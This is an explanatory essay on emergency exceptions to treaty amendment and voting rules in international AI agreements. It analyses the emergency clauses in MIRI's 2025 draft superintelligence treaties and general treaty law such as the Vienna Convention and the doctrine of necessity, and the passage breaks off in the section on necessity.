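# Emergency exceptions to amendment and unanimity rules in international AI agreements

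## How treaties are changed and what an emergency exception would alter

An emergency exception to a treaty's amendment or voting rules allows states, or an international body, to make a binding decision in a crisis without following the normal procedure. Treaties usually change slowly because each government has to approve the change at home, and some treaties let a single government block a change that all the others want. The issue now arises for artificial intelligence because two draft treaties from 2025 would limit the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and put an executive council in charge. Frontier systems improve within months, so if states can tighten a limit only through ordinary amendment, the limit may be out of date before the amendment takes effect.

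### Making and changing a treaty

Negotiators first adopt a treaty's text, which settles the wording but binds nobody. Governments then sign to signal support. A signatory must already refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains, but it takes on the full obligations only when it ratifies the treaty, formally accepting it as binding. Most of the waiting is for ratification, which can require a parliamentary vote, consultation between ministries, a legal review and new domestic law. The treaty enters into force once the number of states specified in its text have ratified it.

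An amendment, meaning a formal change to the text, normally goes through the same stages as the original treaty. Under the default rule in general treaty law, it binds only the states that accept it. For example, five states, A to E, might have a treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. If only A, B and C accept an amendment lowering the cap, they are bound to each other by the lower cap, while D and E remain under the old one. This split would be untidy but tolerable in a customs treaty. Here it could defeat the purpose of the amendment, because a developer who wants a larger training run can go to D or E, provided those states have the chips.

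### Four ways of deciding

Treaties can depart from the default, and those that do differ mainly in how they treat silence and objection. Suppose A, B and C favour the lower cap, D is undecided and never replies, and E opposes it.

| Rule | Effect of D's silence | Effect of E's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, where all five must accept | Defeats the change | Defeats the change |
| Consensus | None | Defeats the change |
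| Qualified majority, here three-fifths of all parties | None, since A, B and C suffice | None on adoption |
| Tacit acceptance | The change binds D when the deadline passes | E stays outside; the change binds the rest |

People often use "unanimity" and "consensus" interchangeably, but the two rules treat silence differently. Under consensus, the chair asks whether any state formally objects, and a state that dislikes the proposal can let it through by staying silent. Under a unanimity rule that requires all five parties to accept, a government that fails to respond because of an administrative oversight blocks the proposal just as a firm opponent would.

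The required majority also needs to be chosen carefully. The change fails if the rule requires four-fifths of all parties, because D's silence leaves it one vote short. It also fails at four-fifths of those voting, because only three of the four voted for it. It passes at two-thirds of those voting.

None of this determines which states the change binds. A conference can adopt an amendment by majority and still leave each state free to ratify or not, in which case E can be outvoted without being bound. A majority rule removes E's veto in practice only if the treaty also makes the result binding on the minority. Tacit acceptance removes the wait for D's parliament but still lets E opt out.

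An emergency clause is a treaty provision that changes who may decide, by what vote or how fast once someone has declared an emergency. It can change any of these without changing the others. If a clause cuts the deadline to 48 hours but keeps unanimity, E can still veto the decision. A clause that removes the veto would still be close to useless in a crisis if the result had to go to five parliaments for approval. To bind an unwilling state quickly, the clause has to change both the voting rule and the requirement for parliamentary approval.

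### Three legal routes that people confuse

Suppose the five-state treaty allows a council to halt any party's training run for ninety days once a technical panel certifies that a developer has lost control of a model. The certification is the trigger, the condition that must be met before anyone can use the clause. The ninety-day limit is the sunset, after which the order lapses unless the council renews it. If E votes against the order, it is still bound, because it consented to such orders in advance and in general terms when it ratified the treaty.

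Without the clause, A would break the treaty if it cut E's data centres off from a network that the treaty obliges A to keep open, even if a model in those data centres were attacking hospitals abroad. A could plead necessity, a defence in international law that excuses a breach when it was the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. If the plea succeeded, A would escape responsibility for the breach. But the treaty would stay as it was and nobody else would acquire a duty, so E would not have to switch anything off.

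A council can also claim more power than the states gave it. Suppose the treaty requires the council to "monitor compliance", and in the crisis the council orders E to shut the model down, reasoning that monitoring would otherwise be pointless. The order's effect depends largely on how the states react. It has no practical effect if E refuses and the others do nothing, but if E obeys and the others don't protest, the council's broad reading of the treaty may become accepted practice.

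Evidence for one of these can easily be mistaken for evidence for another. Hardly anyone would blame A for disconnecting an attacking system, but that intuition only supports excusing A and doesn't give a council authority over E. Similarly, a record of councils successfully stretching their mandates would show that states sometimes tolerate this, but not that they agreed to it.

### How much delay costs

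The Kigali Amendment is a reasonable example of how long it ordinarily takes to amend a treaty. It added hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases used in refrigeration, to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer. The parties adopted the amendment on 15 October 2016, and it entered into force about 26 and a half months later, on 1 January 2019, but only for the states that had ratified it. China accepted it in June 2021 and the United States in October 2022, six years after adoption.

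The usual measure of AI's pace is the task horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI models can do on their own, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Later estimates are longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave 4.2 months for a stricter measure, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave roughly four months.

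If the horizon doubles every four months or a little more, it would double six to seven times between the Kigali Amendment's adoption and its entry into force, growing by a factor of about 80 to 100. At METR's doubling time of 89 days, it would grow by a factor of more than 500. At the average doubling time METR found for the period since 2019, about 196 days, it would grow by a factor of about 17.

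These extrapolations are shaky. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had already reached that range by spring 2026. A longer time horizon also doesn't necessarily mean more danger. Still, a negotiator who wrote a capability limit into an amendment would be guessing at systems with horizons somewhere between 17 and 500 times longer than those of the systems under negotiation, and such a wide range would itself make the limit hard to set.

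The Kigali Amendment took longer to enter into force than ratification required. It had the twenty ratifications it needed by November 2017, after thirteen months, and the rest of the wait came from a start date that the negotiators had chosen. No ratification rule would have shortened the seven years of negotiation that followed the first proposals in 2009. Some amendments take far longer to enter into force. The Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, set emission targets for 2013 to 2020 and entered into force on the last day of 2020.

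Chernobyl is probably the best evidence against the need for an exception. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. States adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September, and it entered into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues from cases like this that a crisis shortens decision times and weakens vetoes, so agreement that looked impossible becomes possible. It recommends that governments have "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks ready for that moment. If this argument is right, an AI crisis might loosen the ordinary procedure without any special clause.

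But the 1986 convention was easy to accept. It required states to tell each other about accidents, needed only three of them to enter into force, and bound only those that joined. An order to stop a training run is a much heavier obligation, and six months is a long time to wait if the system is already out of control.

### Where agreements stand in December 2026

Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and his co-author argue that the warnings AI company leaders issued in 2026 justify urgent international legal work to regulate the technology (Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*). That work has little existing law to build on.

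The only treaty devoted to regulating AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The convention is open to states outside Europe. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) describes a slow process in which a negotiating committee took over in 2022, European Commission officials deliberately delayed the talks until EU governments gave them a mandate that November, and serious negotiation began only in spring 2023. The Council of Europe adopted the text on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), and opened it for signature that September.

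The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and then a further three months before it can enter into force (LexBlog). By October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, according to the Dutch government's party table (Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, which counts towards the five ratifications but not the three from member states, because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe. Even if four more ratifications, three of them from member states, had arrived in December, the convention could not have taken effect before April 2027. More time has already passed since its adoption than Kigali took to enter into force.

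Even in force, the convention would not create an emergency power. It would set up a Conference of the Parties to interpret the text and track how states carry it out, but Portfolio notes that this body is neither a court nor a sanctioning authority. Hoxtell expects exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect, and private companies build nearly all frontier AI. The convention, which is the first binding AI treaty, also has the unanimity problem, because its amendment article requires every party to accept a change.

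The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, and the United States is the only government involved, so there is no treaty to amend and no other state that could be outvoted. President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported commitments on internal controls and outside auditing.

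After a summit in late September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and the White House said it would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the work had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.

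It is unclear whether the delegations held a separate session by the end of November, but Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, which is close to Bessent's version but vaguer. The presidents are due to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

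A hotline for warnings between the US and China is useful in an emergency, and it may be about as much as the two governments can agree on. Lee (2026) argues roughly this in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, saying that a global agreement could take years and that emergency safeguards may be the minimum common ground in the meantime. But a hotline only carries information, and it does not give either government or any third body the right to order anything.

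China has also led the founding of a World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 states signed its agreement in Shanghai, and nine more have signed since. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) lists its tasks as sharing experience and technology, aligning national strategies, and running joint research and education projects. The list includes no crisis powers. An international AI agency is still only a proposal, though more than 30 political leaders have endorsed one, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

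As of December 2026, no known binding agreement gives an international body an emergency power designed for frontier AI. Two existing powers come close. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but this is an ordinary regulatory power and applies only to the EU market. The UN Security Council can bind every UN member when it finds a threat to international peace, and nothing in the UN Charter excludes threats from AI systems. But any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such a decision.

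## Emergency clauses in draft AI agreements

Two draft treaties from late 2025 contain an emergency clause for frontier AI, in almost the same words. Each would let a single official change the limits on AI training immediately and without a vote, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. Six votes on a council of fifteen could be enough for approval under the September draft, while the November draft would require both the United States and China to agree.

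The September draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and appears on its website. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every cognitive task) with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all parties, an Executive Council and a technical secretariat.

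Two months later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, published a revised version. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) replaced the fifteen-member council with one that initially has two members, the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses and expect governments to redraft the text with expert help. The July 2026 conference version (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2026) still stated that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

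Nobody has negotiated these draft clauses, so it would be unfair to read them as finished law. They are still useful because working through their wording shows which questions an emergency clause has to settle.

### What the Director-General could change

Both drafts limit AI development mainly by restricting the amount of computing used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The November draft requires developers to report and get approval for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the limit is 10^23 FLOP. The most advanced models already exceed the 10^24 limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed it by mid-2025, and estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, used about four times the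 limit.

The second control requires owners of "covered chip clusters" to keep them in declared facilities that are open to inspection. A covered chip cluster is any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The third control restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, research on methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and the design of better AI chips.

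The emergency clause in Article III of the September draft allows the Director-General, who heads the technical body, to change the FLOP thresholds, the size of covered clusters and the boundaries of restricted research immediately if "inaction poses a security risk". The November draft uses the same wording. The change then lasts thirty days.

This power meets the test for binding an unwilling state quickly because it removes the vote and the wait for parliaments. But the Director-General cannot use it to create a new kind of duty, change the voting rules or order a named company to switch off a model it has already trained.

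The drafts specify the trigger much less precisely than the subject matter. Neither draft defines a security risk, sets a standard of evidence, or requires a second person to certify that the risk exists, so the Director-General apparently decides alone whether the condition is met. The main safeguards are therefore the thirty-day sunset and the vote that follows it.

### How the emergency route compares with amendment

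| | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, with room to add others |
| Emergency change | Director-General alone, for thirty days | Director-General alone, for thirty days |
| Keeping it after thirty days | Majority of members present and voting, with at least ten members present | Both powers |
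| Ordinary technical change | Technical secretariat, with a majority of the Council | Technical body, subject to either power's veto |
| Amendment | Acceptance by all parties with no negative vote; 90 days' silence can suffice | Both powers; other parties can only make recommendations |

Amending the September treaty would be very hard. Under Article XIV, a third of the parties must support a proposal before anyone formally considers it, and a single negative vote can then defeat it. The only shortcut is for the Executive Council to recommend the change to all parties, in which case silence for 90 days counts as approval. This procedure is weaker than ordinary tacit acceptance, because one rejection defeats the change for everybody. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar procedure for technical changes.

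If the September treaty had 150 parties, any one of them could block an amendment to the main text. The emergency clause would be an exception to this unanimity rule, because it would let the Director-General and perhaps six Council members change the training limit.

November is different because the United States and China can easily amend it. The Council circulates a proposed amendment to all parties with an explanation, but the amendment takes effect as soon as the Council's members agree, with no waiting period or ratification. The two governments could therefore rewrite the whole agreement for every other party within a day, at least under its own terms, and would hardly need an emergency clause. The clause matters only while they have not yet agreed. It gives them up to thirty days to do so with the new limit already in place.

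Both drafts also have a third route, for ordinary technical changes, which makes the emergency clause seem less important. Under the September draft, the secretariat can change definitions and methods with the support of a majority of the Council, which has to seek consensus for only 24 hours before it votes. A Council that met promptly could therefore approve an ordinary change within days. The emergency clause saves those days and, more significantly, lets a change operate for a month without majority support.

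The November wording on ordinary changes is inconsistent. Article III has the technical body "propose" them, which suggests that the Council must approve. Article XIV has the technical body make the changes itself, subject to a veto, and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes the same procedure. If Article XIV is right, an ordinary change stays in force unless somebody vetoes it, whereas an emergency change lapses after thirty days unless both powers approve it. A Director-General who wanted a lasting cut would then do better to avoid the emergency clause. This is an inference from the wording, and the drafters are unlikely to have intended it.

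### Running one cut through both drafts

An algorithmic advance is probably the clearest case for using the clause. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. They also cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, gave a 7.2-fold saving by itself. Suppose a laboratory finds a method that saves a factor of ten, or a little more than two years of average progress at once. A run just under the 10^24 limit would now produce a model that used to need 10^25. The Director-General responds by cutting the limit to 10^23. (Assume that both treaties start from the November figure.)

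For the first thirty days, the two drafts work much the same way. Governments must stop anyone in their territory from training above the new limit. Under the November draft, a government that discovers a run over the limit must report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval.

Under the September draft, the cut then goes to the fifteen-member Council. If there is no consensus after 24 hours, the Council decides by a majority of members "present and voting". Keeping the cut takes eight votes if all fifteen members vote, but the quorum is ten, so six votes are enough if only ten members attend and all of them vote. The number can be lower still because "present and voting" normally excludes abstentions. If ten members attend and three abstain, four votes are enough. The permanent members of the Security Council have guaranteed seats but no veto, so eight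 elected members could keep the cut in place even if all five permanent members opposed it.

Opponents could end the cut more easily by staying away than by voting no. The cut lapses unless the Council approves it, and the Council cannot approve anything without ten members present, so six absences would be enough. Defeating it at a full meeting would take eight votes. The five permanent members and one ally could therefore end the cut by not attending. The September draft has no rule for a Council that fails to reach its quorum, which seems like a serious omission because the measure ends if the Council does nothing.

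Under the November draft, the cut lapses after thirty days if either China or the United States objects or fails to reach a decision. Each new Council member would add another veto, which Scher and colleagues give as a reason to keep the Council small.

Under the November draft, the United States and China can each veto a change to the training limit in the Council, but either can also block new declared training runs without the other's agreement. Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If China vetoed a cut in the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, the United States could still tell its inspectors to reject every new run between those two sizes, anywhere in the coalition. China could do the same if the United States vetoed the cut. The two powers have to agree only if they want to write the lower limit into the rules. This makes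 the draft more protective than its Council rule suggests, but it also lets each power obstruct the other's permitted research for reasons unrelated to safety.

Inspectors can only refuse runs they know about, and the cut makes it easier to break the limit with an unregistered cluster. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s working at half their capacity would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. The draft can leave clusters of 16 or fewer unmonitored because of that two-year wait. Once the limit falls to 10^23, however, a cluster of 16 could break it in about 73 days. To restore the two-year barrier, the Director-General would have to limit unmonitored clusters to fewer than two chips, and Scher and colleagues already expect clusters below 100 chips to be difficult to find.

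The emergency clause allows a change in the cluster size limit, but thirty days is a short time to carry one out. Honest developers can comply with a lower training limit overnight, whereas a lower cluster size limit may require moving chips. When the agreement first takes effect, governments have 120 days to find covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities. The November draft sets no timetable for clusters that become covered later. If governments needed close to 120 days for those as well, a thirty-day measure would lapse before they had finished moving the chips.

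### What the wording leaves open

The clause permits "changes" and doesn't limit the Director-General to tightening. For example, a Director-General who believed that a rogue project outside the treaty was close to a dangerous system might raise the limit so that a trusted laboratory could build a defense against it. The clause's wording alone would allow this, because inaction would pose a security risk.

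Loosening a limit is more dangerous than tightening it, because a model trained during the thirty days would still exist after the old limit returned. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, about 3,900 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in that time, and the largest data centres hold more than 100,000. Scher and colleagues present their amendment rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, since relaxing them requires consensus. On this reading, the emergency clause leaves a month-long gap in that protection. In the November draft, the requirement for inspectors' approval narrows the gap, because either power could refuse the run. This safeguard would fail only if the Director-General also raised the 10^22 FLOP threshold at which approval becomes necessary, which the clause also covers.

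Neither draft bars the Director-General from issuing the same change again on day 31. Twelve consecutive orders would keep a temporary limit in place for nearly a year without any approval. A court or a careful legal adviser would probably reject this, since the approval requirement would mean very little if the Director-General could keep renewing an order alone. But they would have to infer what the drafters meant, because neither text addresses the point. The political remedy is to recall the Director-General, which takes a two-thirds majority under the September draft. Under the November draft it appears to take the consent of both powers, so either one could block a recall.

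Neither draft also sets another expiry date for an emergency change once the Council approves it. The cut to 10^23 would remain the limit until someone changed it again, even if the advance that prompted it turned out to be much smaller than first thought.

The November draft leaves it unclear whether a Council member can veto an emergency change during its first thirty days. Each member has a veto over the technical body's decisions, and an emergency change looks like such a decision. If that general veto applies, China could cancel the cut within an hour, and the change would not be guaranteed to last a month. But the emergency clause provides that changes "remain in effect for thirty days" and mentions the veto only for what happens afterwards, so a lawyer could argue that this specific rule overrides the general one. The supporting material points weakly towards the general veto. Scher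 and colleagues' notes describe rapid decisions that must survive any member's veto, and in MIRI's summary, emergency updates last "up to" thirty days. The September draft has a milder ambiguity, since a Council vote against the change on day 2 might end it that day or on day 30.

The September version's list of ordinary technical changes runs from Article IV to Article X and includes Article VIII, on restricted research. The November version omits Article VIII from the list, in both Article III and Article XIV, and Scher and colleagues give no reason. Yet Article VIII allows the technical body to modify the research categories by the process in Article III, and the body is expected to do so, according to the notes to a later article. On a literal reading, Article III mentions research boundaries only in its emergency process.

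This is most likely a drafting slip. The drafters may instead have thought the list unnecessary, because Article VIII already gives the job of revising the categories to a Research Controls division with a representative from every party. Or they may have wanted research restrictions to be harder to change, but that doesn't fit the notes. Even if it is a slip, a government that disliked a routine update to the research rules could argue that only an amendment or a thirty-day emergency change was lawful. The technical body would then have a reason to declare emergencies for ordinary maintenance, and if it did so every few months, the emergency clause would soon become routine.

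### Acting alone, and leaving

The September and November drafts also contain a clause on Protective Actions (Article XII in both). It allows one state to act alone against an AI project elsewhere that it believes is aimed at superintelligence. In the November draft, the state needs credible evidence, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. Unlike with the Director-General's power, no common body decides anything before the state acts.

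The two clauses are connected, though. Under Article II of the September draft and its November equivalent, training above the limit without the agency's authorisation counts as an attempt to create superintelligence. Once the Director-General cuts the limit to 10^23, an unauthorised run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP falls under that presumption. Under the November draft, the same run a day earlier would have broken only the rules on reporting and approval. A run that already had approval is presumably exempt, although no provision covers whether an earlier approval survives the cut. One official's judgement could therefore expose more projects to unilateral action before any state has voted, which seems a bigger consequence than the change in the limit itself.

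The review is weak against the states most able to act. The November draft requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions but doesn't define the word. If a finding that an action was disproportionate counts as proactive, the United States could block a finding against itself, because no rule requires a member to step aside when the Council reviews that member's conduct. If the finding isn't proactive, the draft states no rule for making it, and the consequences that could follow, such as requiring extra monitoring or calling for sanctions, still look proactive. Either way, a Council member that acted could probably protect itself, while the two members could together condemn any other state that acted.

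The Council in the September draft decides most questions by majority, so an accused permanent member could lose a vote. The Council can also report compliance matters to the conference, where each party has one vote. This is an advantage of the September structure, though a powerful state might be less willing to join a body that could rule against it.

A state that objects to an emergency change could also try to leave. The November draft allows a party to withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice in similar circumstances. During the twelve months, the departing state must help ensure that it cannot build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must transfer its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment to approved control outside its territory or make them permanently inoperable.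 Article XV of the September draft contains the same duty.

A state therefore cannot escape a thirty-day order by withdrawing. Notice given on the day of the cut would take effect about eleven months after the cut had lapsed or the Council had approved it. A state that left would lose far more hardware than the order had affected, and under both drafts it would still be exposed to Protective Actions. This harsh rule has a good reason, since a party could otherwise import chips under the treaty's protection and then leave to start a race. But it makes the emergency clause more burdensome for every state considering whether to join. Under the November draft, this burden falls mostly on parties other than the United States and China, because they have no vote on the Council and cannot leave quickly. The United States and China can veto what they dislike, and the draft doesn't suspend a Council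 member's veto after it gives notice, so a departing power might keep a say over the terms of its own exit.

### Other proposals

The idea of a treaty cap on training predates these drafts. In 2023, when there were few concrete treaty texts, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development above a "Moratorium Threshold", drawing on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The emergency clauses try to solve a problem with any such threshold, which is that it becomes less restrictive as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, an unchanged cap will permit the equivalent of nine times as much computing after two years.

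The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, another proposal from 2025, grants in advance the power to pause AI development. An official who uses this power applies the treaty without changing any of its limits, so the power isn't an exception to the amendment rules.

The November draft already has a small version of this authority. If monitoring of an approved run reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the technical body can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. After the tenfold advance, it might pause every monitored run between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, which would achieve most of what the cut would. The pause would have no thirty-day limit and would stand unless either power vetoed it, whereas the emergency cut needs both powers' approval. For declared training runs, the pause looks like the better tool. Undeclared runs above 10^22 FLOP already break the agreement,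 because developers must report them and get approval first. Runs below 10^22 need neither reporting nor approval, so the emergency clause is still necessary in case an algorithmic advance makes them dangerous and the threshold has to be lowered to cover them.

The November design depends heavily on American and Chinese cooperation. Martin and Kelly (2026) offer some support for it in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, where they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Their companion piece, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that states can constrain frontier development in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited.

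If Martin and Kelly are right, giving both governments a veto is less dangerous than it looks, since neither would want a necessary limit to fail. But the two governments could still disagree about a particular cut. Beijing might doubt that the algorithmic advance was real, or suspect that American laboratories had already finished their runs above 10^23 and wanted to stop Chinese ones. Inspectors could help with the second doubt by checking which runs had taken place. They would help less with the first unless the laboratory that made the discovery was willing to show its method to a rival, and the agreement is meant to keep exactly that kind of knowledge from spreading.

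Governments are at an earlier stage. *Look to the Skies*, a commentary on what AI policy could learn from aviation, lists the ideas leaders brought to the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Türkiye proposed a UN convention, Singapore proposed a framework convention, and both Germany and Singapore wanted mandatory testing and incident reporting.

The same commentary argues for settling emergency procedures in advance. When a data failure led the US aviation regulator to stop flights across the country, more than 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely over four hours, and airlines cancelled or diverted international flights under standing protocols. Everyone knew the procedure beforehand, which is the best argument for having any emergency clause. The comparison is weaker on authority, because the regulator already controlled the airspace it closed and didn't have to overrule another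 government.

An AI treaty would first need someone to hold that authority. At the same Assembly, more than 30 countries backed a declaration led by Finland and Norway, but on new institutions it only urged governments to explore whether AI needs one.

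## Whether general treaty law permits a bypass

General treaty law has no procedure for imposing a new limit on a state that refuses it, even in a crisis. If an AI treaty had no emergency clause, willing parties could still tighten the rules among themselves within days. A party facing a severe and immediate danger might also have an excuse for breaking its own obligations, but neither option would give a state the right to enter another country's data centre.

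Most of the rules are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. Many of its rules still bind the United States because they restate customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from states' settled practice.

Suppose the five-state treaty caps training runs and requires its parties to keep selling each other AI chips. It has no emergency clause and no inspection rights. A developer in E begins a run that A's experts consider dangerous, and A wants to inspect it or stop it. E is breaking the treaty if the run exceeds the cap, but otherwise it is complying, however dangerous the model may be.

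### Changing the rules by agreement

Article 39 allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement. Article 40 requires them to notify every party of the proposal and let each one join the negotiations, but it sets no minimum waiting time. Under Article 12, a signature alone can bind a state if the negotiating states agree that it will. A, B and C could therefore sign a lower cap and be bound by it the same day, if their constitutions allow it. The old cap would still govern their relations with E under Article 30.

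Article 41 lets some of the parties change the treaty between themselves. If the treaty neither provides for nor prohibits such side agreements, they must not affect the other parties' rights and duties or undercut the treaty's purpose. An agreement among A, B and C to adopt a stricter cap or to inspect each other's data centres would easily meet both conditions. The three could not agree to raise the cap, because that would defeat its purpose. Nor could they agree to stop selling chips to E, because the treaty gives E a right to buy them.

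States can also suspend a treaty, which removes duties for a time. Article 57 allows this if all the parties consent, and Article 58 lets some of them suspend provisions between themselves on conditions much like those in Article 41. Suspension would help if a treaty duty obstructed the response. For example, A and B might suspend a confidentiality rule that kept them from sharing test results. But it would not stop E's run, because the treaty doesn't require E to carry it out. Suspending the whole treaty would make things worse by removing the cap.

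### Getting out of a treaty

The leading judgment on escaping a treaty in an emergency is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build a system of dams on the Danube as a joint investment. Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and later abandoned it, fearing damage to wildlife, groundwater and Budapest's drinking water. Czechoslovakia responded with a substitute scheme on its own territory. In May 1992, Hungary announced that it was ending the treaty, citing necessity, impossibility, changed circumstances, a breach by Czechoslovakia and new environmental law. That October, Czechoslovakia diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the river into a canal. The Court rejected all five of Hungary's grounds for ending the treaty.

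If E's run exceeded the cap, A could rely on Article 60, on material breach. A material breach is an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose, and a training cap is surely essential to a treaty made to limit training. The other four parties could then suspend or end the treaty, either with E or among all five, but they would have to agree unanimously, so D could block them. A could also suspend the treaty for itself alone if E's breach had radically changed every party's position. An AI cap plausibly meets that condition, since each state accepts the limit on the understanding that its rivals will too.

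Suspending the treaty is a poor remedy here. It would give A the right to exceed the cap too but would not stop E's unlawful run, and this could start a race.

The remedy may also come too late. Czechoslovakia started building its substitute dam in November 1991, but the International Court of Justice found that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water almost a year later. Hungary had given notice of termination before the diversion, so its notice was premature. By the same reasoning, E could build a data centre designed for a run far above the cap without breaching the treaty, unless the treaty also prohibited the preparations. The Court also noted that Hungary had given only six days' notice. Article 65 normally allows the other parties at least three months to object to a suspension or termination, except in cases of special urgency.

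A breach by E would also let A take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that respond to another state's wrong. For example, A might withhold chips it had promised to sell to E. It would first have to call on E to stop, and the measure would have to be proportionate and reversible. Stopping chip deliveries fits these conditions fairly well, but destroying the trained model in a cyberattack does not. Czechoslovakia's diversion was disproportionate to Hungary's wrong because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river. If E's run were below the cap, A could take no countermeasures unless E had broken some other obligation.

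Impossibility, in Article 61, is much narrower than the word suggests. An object indispensable to the treaty must have permanently disappeared, as might happen if an earthquake destroyed the only facility able to monitor chips. Danger and expense don't count, and states at the conference that drafted the Vienna Convention refused to extend the rule to serious financial difficulties. Hungary's impossibility argument failed in the Danube case because the treaty let both governments balance economic and environmental needs by negotiation, and because Hungary's own failure to build had helped end the joint operation. A would have an even weaker case, since nothing the AI treaty relies on has vanished.

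Article 62, on changed circumstances, looks more promising for a fast-moving technology. A would have to show that the change was unforeseen, that the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, and that the change radically transformed the obligations still to be performed. Hungary pointed to the end of the socialist economic system, the project's falling profitability, and advances in environmental knowledge and law. The International Court of Justice considered the political and economic systems too loosely connected to a treaty about energy, flood control and navigation. It found that expected profits had not fallen far enough to transform the obligations, that new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and that the treaty already contained articles to accommodate it.

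That last point would be a serious obstacle for A. An AI treaty would almost certainly mention rapid progress in its preamble, and any procedure for updating its technical limits would show that the negotiators expected change. A might have a stronger case if it had accepted the cap because dangerous training needed huge, visible clusters, and a new method then made such training possible with a few dozen chips. But A's obligation to stay below the cap would be no heavier than before, so the plea would probably still fail. Even if the plea succeeded, it would only release A from the treaty, and E's developer could carry on.

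### The test for necessity

Necessity seems a better fit, since it exists for emergencies. Article 25 of the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), drafted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, sets the test. The act must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. A state cannot plead necessity if the obligation rules out the plea, or if the state contributed to the emergency.

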